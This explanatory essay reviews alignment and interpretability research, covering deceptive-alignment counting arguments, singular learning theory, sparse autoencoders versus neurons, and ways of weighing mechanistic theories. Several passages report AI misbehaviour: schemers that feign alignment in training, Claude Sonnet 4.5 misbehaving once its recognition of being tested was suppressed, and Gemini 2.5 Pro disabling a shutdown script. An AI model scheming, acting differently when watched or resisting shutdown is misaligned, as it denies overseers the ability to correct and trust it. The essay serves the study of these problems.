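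The best-known version is Hubinger's talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022). A deceptively aligned model, or schemer, behaves well in training in order to get through it and pursue some other goal later. Hubinger assumed that training is demanding enough that every successful model understands exactly what its developers want. He then compared three kinds of model, using Buck Shlegeris's analogy of people who follow the Bible. Christ follows it because he shares God's values. Martin Luther follows it because he wants to do whatever the Bible tells him. Blaise Pascal follows it because he fears punishment, and he could privately care about anything.

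There is only one possible Christ model, but there are several Luther models, because they can refer to the Bible in different ways, and a Pascal model for every possible long-term goal. Hubinger made the argument more concrete using description length. He imagined a model as a body of knowledge, a planning method and an objective. All three kinds of model need the same knowledge and planning, so they differ mainly in how many bits it takes to write down the objective.

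Suppose, for illustration, that everything the developers want takes 100 bits to write down and "more gold coins" takes 20. If the probability that training produces an objective of C bits is proportional to 2⁻ᶜ, the coin objective is 2⁸⁰, or about 10²⁴, times as likely as the developers' objective. Hubinger thought developers might easily overcome a disadvantage of 10 bits, but that one of 10,000 bits might require a completely different way of training. He didn't know how large the actual disadvantage was.

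He also considered the case where the outcome depends on the route training takes. A model might begin with a crude short-term goal, such as collecting coins in the current game. Once it understands its training, one small change could make that goal long-term, and it would then work out for itself that it should cooperate with training. Teaching it to care about what the developers want might take many separate corrections, one for each time it fixes on the wrong thing. A duckling makes this kind of mistake when it follows a human because a human was the first thing it saw.

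A preference for fast computation might help, because a schemer has to do extra reasoning. Hubinger doubted that developers could impose this preference without losing too much performance, and he again cited double descent. The smallest Transformer that fits its translation data exactly is at the peak of the double descent curve, where test error is worst, so he concluded that selecting for speed makes models generalize badly. In 2019 he had taken double descent as evidence that training favors both simple functions and fast ones.

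By 2022 there were good reasons to doubt that bad results at the peak of the double descent curve show that small, fast models must generalize badly, because tuned regularization can remove the peak. Hubinger proposed a test of his account, which predicts no peak if one adds candidate models in order of simplicity instead of size.

### The overfitting parody

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope attacked this whole form of reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). Their main target was Joe Carlsmith's report on scheming, which used a similar count. They constructed a parallel argument about overfitting. Networks that generalize must give particular answers on new inputs, while networks that overfit can give almost any. There are far more ways to overfit, so by the same reasoning we should expect training to produce networks that overfit.

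For adding two four-digit numbers, there are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums. Researchers trained a network on 992 of the problems. The number of functions that get all 992 right has about 430 million digits. Nearly all of those functions are useless on the remaining problems, but the network learned to add.

Goldstein and colleagues showed that bad networks exist by deliberately training some to fit their training data but fail on new examples. These networks got less than 53% of test cases right, when guessing would give 50%, yet their weights were close to those of an ordinary network that got 98.5% right. SGD did not find the bad networks in ordinary training, even though they were numerous and nearby.

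Belrose and Pope traced the mistake to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when there is no reason to favor any. The probabilities then depend on how one divides up the outcomes. They also argued that a trained network is unlikely to have a separate slot for its goal, where coins could be swapped for paperclips without changing anything else. If a goal is only a way of describing behavior, there is no list of goals, separate from behavior, to count.

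Hubinger replied in the comments that one should count settings of the weights rather than functions. Many more settings produce a simple function than a complicated one, so counting settings correctly predicts that networks generalize. Experiments with random weights by Mingard and colleagues support him on this.

Steven Byrnes later added that counting and simplicity are two forms of the same argument, because a short specification leaves the remaining bits free and every way of filling them in counts as another version. According to one commenter, moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels was enough to fix the coin-collecting agent, although countless strange strategies would also have fitted the new levels. Byrnes argued that this agent is a poor guide to schemers, because a schemer would give the right answers in those levels too, whatever it wanted. He agreed that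 counting gives negligible evidence if models can't scheme in this way. After reading his reply, the commenter lowered their rating of the essay, given in a review of past posts, from +9 to +1.

The parody refutes any argument that treats all goals or behaviors as equally likely, but not one that weights them by the real inductive bias. Nobody has measured that bias for goals. Mingard and colleagues could measure it only for functions small enough to write out in full. There is no comparable way to count the settings of a language model's weights that amount to wanting coins, or to tell whether "wanting coins" refers to anything definite in the network.

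The parallel between overfitting and scheming is also imperfect. An overfitted network fails on held-out data, so researchers can detect overfitting and choose methods that avoid it. A capable schemer would pass the same tests as an honest model, so researchers couldn't use good test results to tell the two apart.

Belrose and Pope concluded that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. This goes further than their main argument, because refuting a reason to expect scheming doesn't show that scheming is rare. They did sketch some positive evidence. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes slightly, whereas a schemer would have to react sharply to subtle signs that it could escape. They left a fuller treatment of inductive bias for a later post.

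### Singular learning theory

Some alignment researchers hope to replace such guesses about inductive bias with a mathematical theory. The statistician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory for models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings give the same function. The mathematician Daniel Murfet and the research organization Timaeus are among those applying it to alignment.

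Its core claim is that a Bayesian learner favors solutions surrounded by many other settings that work almost as well. The learning coefficient, λ, measures how quickly the volume of such settings shrinks as one demands a lower loss:

volume ∝ (allowed loss)^λ

Suppose a network has one weight w and its loss is w². Cutting the allowed loss by a factor of 10,000 narrows the range of acceptable weights by a factor of 100, so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the range narrows only by a factor of 10, so λ is 1/4. λ is a refined version of flatness that avoids Dinh and colleagues' objection. In the two-weight model, (1, 1) and (0.1, 10) differ greatly in curvature, but λ is 1/2 at both.

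With n training examples and an average loss of L, a Bayesian learner approximately prefers the solution with the smallest value of

nL + λ ln n

Suppose one solution has zero loss and a λ of 50, while a simpler one has a loss of 0.01 and a λ of 20. With 1,000 examples, the totals are 345 and 148, so the simpler solution is favored although it fits less well. With 100,000 examples, the totals are 576 and 1,230, so the more accurate one is favored. The preference switches at about 31,000 examples.

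This could matter for alignment if the simpler solution pursues the wrong goal. *You Are What You Eat*, a 2025 position paper by Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, argues that developers align models mostly by choosing their training data, so they need a theory of how data shapes a model's internal structure. Advocates of this approach also hope to detect new structure as it forms during training, even when the loss shows nothing unusual.

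Researchers usually can't calculate λ exactly for a large network, but Lau and colleagues introduced a way to estimate it in 2023. Their method repeatedly adds noise to a trained network's weights while keeping them near the solution, and measures how much the loss rises on average. In 2024 Furman and Lau tested the method on linear networks with up to 100 million weights, for which theory gives the true value, and found it accurate. For ordinary networks there is usually no known value to check against, and the estimate depends on settings such as the step size.

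Hoogland and colleagues tracked the estimate of λ in small Transformers during training (*The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, 2024). They used it to divide training into stages, which largely matched changes in behavior. A language model first learned which words tend to follow each other, then longer phrases, and then how to continue patterns from earlier in the same text. In 2025 Urdshals and colleagues found that the estimate correlated closely with how far they could compress Pythia language models. These results suggest that λ measures something real about a network, but they are only correlations, and they don't concern goals or deception.

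Joar Skalse raised a more basic objection in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023). One could design a model whose lowest-λ settings produce complicated, useless functions. The theory would correctly predict that a Bayesian learner favors those settings, but the model would generalize badly. Explaining why neural networks generalize therefore also requires showing that their low-λ settings produce functions suited to real data, which is close to the simplicity bias the theory was supposed to explain.

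The theory is also about Bayesian learners with large amounts of data, while engineers train networks with SGD. SGD may behave similarly, and the stages in small Transformers are some evidence that it does, but the theorems don't guarantee it.

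## Alignment theories of what networks represent, 2022 to 2026

Researchers would like to look inside a model and see which goal it has, rather than estimate which goals training is likely to produce. Those working on mechanistic interpretability try to make this possible by working out what the parts of a network do. From 2022, much of the field adopted the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping patterns of activity. Researchers then built a tool, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), to separate these patterns. In 2025 SAEs did badly in several tests, and in 2026 some researchers argued that individual neurons were readable after all.

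### Storing two concepts in one number

Some neurons respond to one recognizable thing, such as a curve. Others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The best-known example, a neuron in the image network InceptionV1, responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. If most neurons are like this, a list of what each one responds to won't explain the network.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied how this could happen in a very small network. It compresses a list of features x into a shorter list h, then tries to restore the original:

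h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W holds the weights and b the biases. Training minimizes the squared difference between x and x′, weighted by feature importance. The features are sparse, meaning each is usually zero.

Suppose there are two features but h is a single number. The network could store only the first feature and always output the average for the second. Or it could store both, with weights of 1 and −1, so that h = x₁ − x₂. If x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is 0, h is 0.8 and the network recovers both correctly. If x₂ is 0.6 instead, h is 0.2 and the outputs are 0.2 and 0, both wrong. The better choice depends on how often the features appear together. The table gives the average error when each feature is present independently, with a value spread evenly between 0 and 1.

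| Chance that each feature is present | Error, one feature stored | Error, both stored |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.031 | 0.003 |
| 50% | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 100% | 0.083 | 0.333 |

Trained networks made the same tradeoff. A network with only two numbers to store five features in kept the two most important features if all five were always present. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, and at 90% it stored all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues also showed that a small network can compute with features that share neurons, not only store them.

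A space with thousands of dimensions contains far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions, so a large network could in principle store a great many concepts by giving each one its own direction. Each neuron would then contribute to many concepts and look polysemantic.

Superposition is one possible explanation of polysemantic neurons, but the toy model doesn't show that it is the right one for real networks. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes three ways for neurons to be polysemantic without superposition. In one, there are no more concepts than neurons and the concepts have perpendicular directions, but those directions don't line up with the neurons. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) points out that most research on superposition used features that occur independently of each other. Real concepts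 are often correlated, as "beach" and "sand" are.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If a network does store concepts as overlapping directions, a second model might be able to recover them. An SAE takes a list of activations x and approximates it as a sum of directions from a large learned dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each dᵢ is a direction of length 1, and fᵢ is the strength of that feature, which can't be negative. Training minimizes

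squared error of the approximation + λ × sum of the strengths

The second term keeps most of the strengths at zero. Suppose the activations are (1, 1) and the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). Using the first two directions takes a total strength of 2, while using the third alone takes 1.41, so training favors the third. This is correct if the network represents that pattern as one concept. But if (1, 0) means "red" and (0, 1) means "triangle", training still favors a feature for red triangles, whether or not the network uses one.

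*Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) applied the method to a one-layer Transformer with 512 neurons and argued that the neuron isn't a natural unit for human understanding. The main dictionary had 4,096 features, including ones for Arabic script and DNA sequences. A rater scored features and neurons from 0 to 14, without knowing which were which, on how well a single explanation fitted them. The median feature scored 12 and the median neuron 0. The paper described the next main obstacle to understanding large language models as "engineering rather than science".

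Researchers succeeded in scaling SAEs to large models. In May 2024 the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online interpretability journal, published dictionaries of up to 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model. When the researchers strongly amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model described itself as the bridge. Other features responded to deception, flattery and insecure code, which raised hopes of using SAEs to monitor models for dangerous behavior. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already named scaling SAEs as one of its two main goals.

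The interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq gave an early warning in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were missing much of what models used. Researchers can test this by replacing a model's activations with the SAE's approximation and measuring how much worse the model predicts text. With the best SAEs of the time, the model usually did only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Papers tended to report this decline on a scale that made it look small.

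### Readable features in random networks

The case for SAEs rested largely on how readable their features were. In January 2025 Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested whether readability shows that an SAE has found something the network learned. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to about 7 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. One language model then wrote a description of each feature, and another tried to predict from the description which texts would activate the feature.

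In many settings the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones. This can happen because a random network still gives each word its own pattern of activations, and an SAE can find those patterns. The features describe the text more than anything the network has learned to do with it. Heap and colleagues first called their paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, then renamed it *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). The new title is fairer, because the result discredits the score as evidence but doesn't show that features from trained networks are meaningless.

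Other interpretability methods have the same weakness. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) lists several that produce plausible explanations of random networks. It compares these explanations to the results of a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent responses to the people's emotions. The neuroscientists had deliberately left out a statistical correction to show how easily false positives occur. The paper proposes testing every explanation against an explicit alternative.

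*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a related test that kept the language model unchanged and randomized parts of the SAE. SAEs with random directions or random activation patterns scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and did about as well at editing the model's behavior. On artificial data with known features, trained SAEs accounted for 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the true features. The second result is more damaging because it shows that an SAE can approximate its data well while learning the wrong features.

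### Comparisons with simpler methods

An SAE could be useful even if its features aren't the network's own. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, tested two uses on the language models Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the steering task, a method had to make the model include a given concept in its answers. A language model rated whether each answer contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently, and these ratings gave a combined score from 0 to 2. In the detection task, a method had to recognize texts containing the concept, where guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

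| Method | Steering | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Asking in the prompt | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | 0.62 | not tested |
| Difference in means | 0.24 | 0.94 |
| Linear probe | 0.10 | 0.94 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| SAE feature, chosen with labeled examples | 0.16 | 0.92 |

Difference in means subtracts the average activations on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the activations. Both need labeled examples, which an SAE doesn't, so the comparison in the first SAE row is somewhat unequal. In the second SAE row, using examples to choose the feature brought the detection score close to the others, so much of the detection problem lay in the feature labels, but it didn't improve steering. The probe was also excellent at detection and nearly useless for steering,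 so a direction that can be used to detect a concept doesn't necessarily control it.

In February 2025 Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues looked for situations where SAEs ought to have an advantage. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) covers 113 classification datasets under four kinds of difficulty: few training examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. The researchers asked whether someone who picks the best of several ordinary methods for each dataset would do better with SAE probes as an additional option. SAE probes sometimes won, but adding them gave no consistent gain. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers write that they had wanted SAEs to win and that promising results had fooled them several times. Each time, the advantage disappeared once they compared SAEs against a strong alternative.

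The next month, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results on a task closer to safety, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Linear probes worked almost perfectly, even on kinds of requests missing from their training data. A single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data, and a combination of about 20 features fit it but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar requests. The team announced that it would lower the priority of basic research on SAEs for the time being. Its other reasons included a failed attempt to use SAEs to remove knowledge from models and growing evidence that dictionaries miss or merge concepts. By December 2025 the team had gone further, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described its shift from ambitious reverse engineering to problems where it could measure progress directly.

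### Replies from the defenders

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), the most direct reply to AxBench, came more than a year later. It found that SAE features could steer almost as well as LoRA on the same benchmark when selected and labeled with a supervised procedure, though LoRA itself had scored well below a simple prompt. The 2025 steering scores therefore understated what the dictionaries contain. But using supervision gives up part of the original appeal of SAEs, which was that they find concepts without anyone having to say what to look for.

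Another defense accepts the negative results but limits their scope. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argued that SAEs are good for discovering unknown concepts but poor for acting on known ones, and all the comparisons above began with a known concept. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) provided some support for this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, using SAEs along with other methods such as searching the training data. An SAE helps in such a search because an investigator can browse its features without knowing what is wrong. However, the experiment didn't compare otherwise identical teams with and without SAEs, so it can't show how much the SAEs contributed.

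### The return to neurons

The critics of 2025 mostly did not challenge superposition itself. If individual neurons were too tangled to interpret, an imperfect SAE might still be the best tool available. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues questioned this reasoning in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They traced which parts of a language model produce a given output and found that explanations built from MLP neurons, the ordinary neurons in a Transformer, could be as sparse as those built from SAE features.

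In October Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire challenged the evidence for superposition. He had co-written the 2020 paper that introduced the idea with an example from InceptionV1, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, apparently stored there for later use. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata says that no later part of the network reads that combination of neurons, and that he knows of no other published circuit of that kind. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that he also found a simpler explanation for the neuron that responds to both cats and cars, which is that it detects a V shape they have in common.

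InceptionV1's last layer had seemed especially hard to interpret, with almost no readable neurons. Cammarata retrained the network with ordinary design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller networks had coarser neurons, with one for cars in general where a larger network had several for different kinds of car. The superposition hypothesis suggests that small networks should instead combine unrelated concepts. This is the strongest part of his case, because he varied the supposed cause, lack of room, and saw a different effect from the predicted one.

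For language models the evidence is more preliminary. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles" and estimates that roughly 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main function. About 7% have two related functions, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. He thinks much of the apparent disorder comes from neurons extending to new patterns by association during training. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

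How much disorder remains depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentage changes with the threshold for ignoring weak activations and with how one groups related meanings. Someone who saw only the end of the "iy" neuron's history might well call it polysemantic. The 90% is only rough, because without a rule fixed in advance, a generous researcher can always find a connection between a neuron's meanings.

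A companion paper from November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), offers firmer measurements. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text to a few groups of neurons called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, a language model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate it. This test was fairly easy because the comparison passages were random and seldom close to the neuron's topic. In a harder test, the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description, which undid 73% of the damage that could be undone after removing the neuron. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

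### Three old objections

Later in November, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, published a similar conclusion using different methods. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* discusses three reasons the field moved away from neurons: a neuron often responds to unrelated inputs, representations seem to change from layer to layer, and facts seem to be spread over many neurons.

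Shone and Dunlap answer the first objection by looking at what a neuron adds to the model's calculation as well as what activates it. An MLP neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream, a running total that passes through all the layers. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to two unrelated questions, one about the password cracker John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it promotes the word "John". They found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

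On the second objection, they moved neurons' outputs between layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning in most layers. They partly accept the third objection. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

These results challenge the belief that neurons are unreadable, and therefore the main reason for training SAEs on neuron activations. They don't rule out superposition elsewhere in the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream, where compression is much more necessary, but not in the neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. Anthropic trained its first SAE on neuron activations and its 2024 SAEs on the residual stream, so evidence that neurons are readable bears more on the first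 SAE than on the later ones.

SAEs assume that concepts in the residual stream are vectors that add together, and that a longer vector means more of the same concept. A July 2024 update on the Transformer Circuits Thread said that if representations turned out not to be linear in this sense, it would be "back to the drawing board". In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single direction that steers a language model toward four different tasks, depending only on how strongly it is applied. He also trained two directions that each steer toward one task but whose sum steers toward an unrelated third. Hewitt searched for these directions deliberately, so his experiment shows that they exist but not that models use them in ordinary operation.

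### The response so far

Reactions to Cammarata's essay ranged from calling it the most important AI paper of the year to calling it a hunch, as Chris Potts of Stanford, a co-author of AxBench, did. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* also reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't consider it a significant update. In the same article, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' workings. Hilton could be right even if neurons are clean, because someone can know what every part of a machine does without knowing how it produces a particular result.

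According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI and Goodfire also held talks about an acquisition or partnership, and OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Like the information bottleneck theory, this work became famous before researchers had done most of the checking.

On 28 November, a group outside Goodfire reported how far the sparsity result holds in other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed to stay within the 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed on each piece of text fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Goodfire's test model needed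 12% when all its active neurons were ranked together. Even if each neuron is clean, an explanation of a single word is hard to use when it involves hundreds of thousands of neurons.

This limits the practical value of clean neurons but is only weak evidence against their existence. Sparsity describes how many neurons matter at once, which reveals little about whether each one has a single meaning. The group plans a separate labeling study of the 90% estimate but hadn't published it by early December.

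Neurons have also been tested on the kind of practical task at which SAEs failed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that neurons steer models about as well as trained methods do, and that they helped an auditor find hidden behaviors. Neurons detected known kinds of harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than simple classifiers trained on labeled examples.

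### Where a model keeps a fact

A smaller dispute concerned location. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, wanted to know where a model stores a fact such as the city in which the Space Needle stands. Their method, causal tracing, has three steps:

1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in downtown" and save all its internal activations.
2. Run it again with noise added to the words "The Space Needle", so that it no longer predicts "Seattle".
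3. Restore the saved activations at one place at a time, and see how much of the probability of "Seattle" comes back.

Restoring the MLP layers around the middle of the model, at the last word of the subject, had a particularly large effect. Meng and colleagues concluded that these layers store facts. They then developed a way to change the weights of one such layer so that the model would place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, for example. The edits worked, which seemed to confirm that those layers stored the facts.

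In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (January 2023), Hase and colleagues edited other layers as well. They report that edits often worked in layers where tracing had found little sign of the fact, and that the tracing results did not indicate which layer was best for replacing an old fact with a new one. They also tried several variants of the task, including erasing and strengthening facts. In one variant, the tracing results were somewhat related to editing success, but the choice of layer was still a far better predictor.

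The residual stream helps explain this. Suppose three layers add 0, 5 and 1 to the score for "Seattle", and "Rome" has a score of 0. Tracing would point to the second layer. But an engineer can make the model answer "Rome" by changing any of the three layers to add 10 to the score for "Rome". A successful edit therefore shows that the layer can affect the answer, as most layers can, but not that the fact was stored there.

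*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) extends the point to another behavior, truthfulness. The best possible edits at randomly chosen locations worked as well as retraining the whole model. The causal tracing measurements are still sound, and they show that restoring certain layers restores the answer, but the experiment didn't test the further claim that the answer is "stored" there.

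### Which parts of the theory stand

Superposition was proposed to explain why many neurons respond to inputs that look unrelated. That observation still holds, and Shone and Dunlap's "John" neuron is an example. The explanation is correct in the toy model and plausible in the residual stream, but it is now in serious doubt for MLP neurons and for InceptionV1, the network that inspired it. The dispute is therefore mainly about how widely the explanation applies, and researchers who applied the toy model to every part of a language model had little direct evidence for doing so.

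SAEs find readable features, but this is weak evidence that a network uses those features, because random networks have readable features too. Researchers expected SAEs to improve monitoring and control, but they mostly haven't for concepts that researchers can name in advance. Whether SAEs can help by discovering unexpected concepts is still an open question, and researchers can now also look for these by studying the network's neurons directly, which doesn't require a second model.

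| Claim | First public version | First serious test or challenge | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition explains polysemantic neurons | March 2020 | October 2026 | 79 |
| Middle layers store facts | February 2022 | January 2023 | 11 |
| SAEs find the features that a network uses | October 2023 | January 2025 | 15 |
| Most neurons have one main job | October 2026 | November 2026 | 1 |

The delay for superposition starts with the 2020 paper on InceptionV1, two and a half years before the toy model. Counting Arora and colleagues' results would reduce that delay to 70 months, and counting Bushnaq's warning would shorten the delay for SAEs by several months. Among the six older cases, the median delay was 9 months and the longest was 39, for batch normalization.

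Like the explanation for batch normalization, superposition was easy to picture and supported a productive line of work that gave people little reason to go back and check it. In both cases, the necessary experiment required few resources. InceptionV1 was small and public, so anyone could have looked for a second circuit like the one with the car and the dogs. Researchers challenged the claim about facts much sooner, probably because it implied a result about editing that they could test with the same models and a clear measure of success.

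## How much weight to give a new mechanistic theory

Many of the experiments that settled these disputes were simple enough to run within weeks of the first preprint. The same kinds of experiment can test any new mechanistic theory, meaning a claim about the internal process or structure that produces a network's behavior. Readers can also turn the results into rough odds that the theory is right, which helps when they have to make a decision before researchers agree.

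### Seven tests

| Test | Dispute that showed its value | Possible in the first month? |
|---|---|---|
| Change the measuring tool | Compression appeared or vanished with the width of the bins | Yes |
| Change the activation function, optimizer or learning rate | Winning tickets lost their advantage at the standard learning rate | Yes, in small networks |
| Run the same analysis on an untrained network | SAE features from random networks were often just as readable | Yes |
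| Compare with a simple baseline | Linear probes beat SAEs at detecting harmful requests | Yes |
| Ask for a prediction made in advance | Flatness measures often failed to predict the effect of adding a layer | Yes, though the answer may take longer |
| Intervene instead of correlating | Networks with batch normalization trained well even after researchers put the covariate shift back | Often |
| Move to a larger model | The search for tickets worked on CIFAR-10 but failed on ImageNet | Only with enough compute |

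Each test can mislead. A second measuring tool helps only if it works differently from the first, since two methods that both bin activations can share an error. If an untrained network gives the same result as a trained one, the result is no evidence that the network learned anything, but the theory may still be true. Comparing a tool with a simple baseline shows whether the tool is worth using, not whether the theory behind it is true.

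The dispute over where language models store facts showed that interventions need their own comparison. A theory's failure in a larger model is the hardest result to interpret, because the data, learning rate and training length usually change along with the model's size.

In *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, Cochran (2026) applied several of these tests to Zhao's claim about the reasoning that language models write out before answering. Zhao sampled five quick answers after each step of a model's reasoning and measured how much they disagreed. Zhao reported that the final answer was more likely to be right if disagreement never rose from one step to the next, but that how much disagreement fell in total made no difference. The evidence for the claim about size was a single run of 300 problems with one model.

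Cochran published his hypotheses and criteria before the main runs, then tested four models on two complete sets of math problems. The claim about falling at every step held for all three standard models on both sets. The claim that the size of the fall makes no difference failed in four of those six cases. For the model Zhao had used, the correlation between the size of the fall and a correct answer was −0.02 on GSM8K, which Zhao had also used, but 0.41 on the harder MATH-500. Cochran had defined "no difference" in advance as a correlation below 0.10, so nobody could later count 0.41 as support for the claim.

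Cochran also tried a simpler signal, the disagreement after the last step alone. By one standard measure, it beat Zhao's signal in all eight combinations of model and problem set. This is weaker evidence, because Cochran hadn't registered the comparison in advance and he graded the same five answers he used to measure the disagreement. His setup also differed from Zhao's in several ways, including more random sampling of the reasoning, which may account for some of the differences in their results.

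### From test results to odds

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a theory holds that training creates a certain structure inside networks. A reader starts at even odds between the theory and the alternative, that the structure is an artifact of the measurement. Each test result then changes the odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if the theory holds / chance of the result if it is an artifact)

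| Result | Chance if the theory holds | Chance if it is an artifact | Ratio | Odds afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rerun in the same setting succeeds | 95% | 80% | 1.19 | 1.2 to 1 |
| The structure also appears with a different estimator | 90% | 30% | 3 | 3.6 to 1 |
| An untrained network doesn't show it | 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 16 to 1 |

Rerunning an experiment with the same setup adds little evidence for a theory, because an artifact of the setup would usually recur too. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's 50 networks all followed similar paths on the information plane, but all 50 used tanh activations and the same bins for estimating mutual information.

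Failures can move the odds further than successes. A failed rerun would have changed even odds to 1 to 4, because a rerun has a 5% chance of failing if the theory holds and a 20% chance if it doesn't. If the theory had passed the first two tests but the untrained network had shown the same structure, the odds would have dropped from 3.6 to 1 to a little worse than 1 to 2. The starting odds also matter. A skeptic who began at 1 to 4 would end at 4 to 1 after the three successes.

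Multiplying the ratios assumes that the tests are independent, meaning that if we knew whether the theory was true, passing one test wouldn't change the chance of passing another. In practice, the same artifact can pass several tests. Suppose the apparent structure only reflects weights that grow during training, as much of the compression in tanh networks did. A different estimator may also show this structure, and the untrained control network won't, because its weights are still small. If an artifact that has passed the estimator test has a 60% chance of passing the control test instead of 20%, the last ratio is only 1.5 and the odds end at about 5 to 1.

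Reruns of the same experiment are the extreme case of correlated evidence, because whatever made the first one succeed will usually make the others succeed. Ten successes would multiply the odds that the theory is right by 5.6 if they were independent, but as reruns they count for little more than one.

The example also omits a third possibility, that the structure is real but the theory is wrong about what it does. Neither the new estimator nor the untrained control would reveal this. The 16 to 1 odds are therefore only odds that the structure is real, and testing the theory's account of what it does would require an intervention.

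### What a theory should have to show

Researchers also disagree about which kind of success should count. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Google DeepMind's team, favors practical use and recommends that each project have a proxy task, an objective task on today's models that tracks progress toward a real safety goal. The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, often judging them by how accurately and sparsely they approximated activations. It now thinks those measures taught it little about whether SAEs were useful. It learned more from practical tests such as the comparison with linear probes.

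The post's main example is a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic found that the model misbehaved in 0% of the company's existing alignment tests, but the model had become much better at recognizing when it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's activations, the misbehavior rate rose to about 8%. This simple method worked better than more complex ones, according to Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025).

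Sometimes the team didn't need to look inside the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro occasionally disabled a script that would have shut it down, which looked like resistance. The team read the model's written reasoning and guessed that conflicting instructions had confused it. When the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

Others think the goal should be to understand the whole model. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability methods have overhead that simpler methods don't. If both are judged on the same metric, researchers will keep whatever beats the baseline, which may not be what best explains the model. A commenter on the DeepMind post added that Newton and Darwin could hardly have planned their discoveries around future uses. The DeepMind team accepts that its approach might miss breakthroughs and wants some researchers to pursue them.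 But it expects too many people to choose curiosity-driven work anyway, because they enjoy it.

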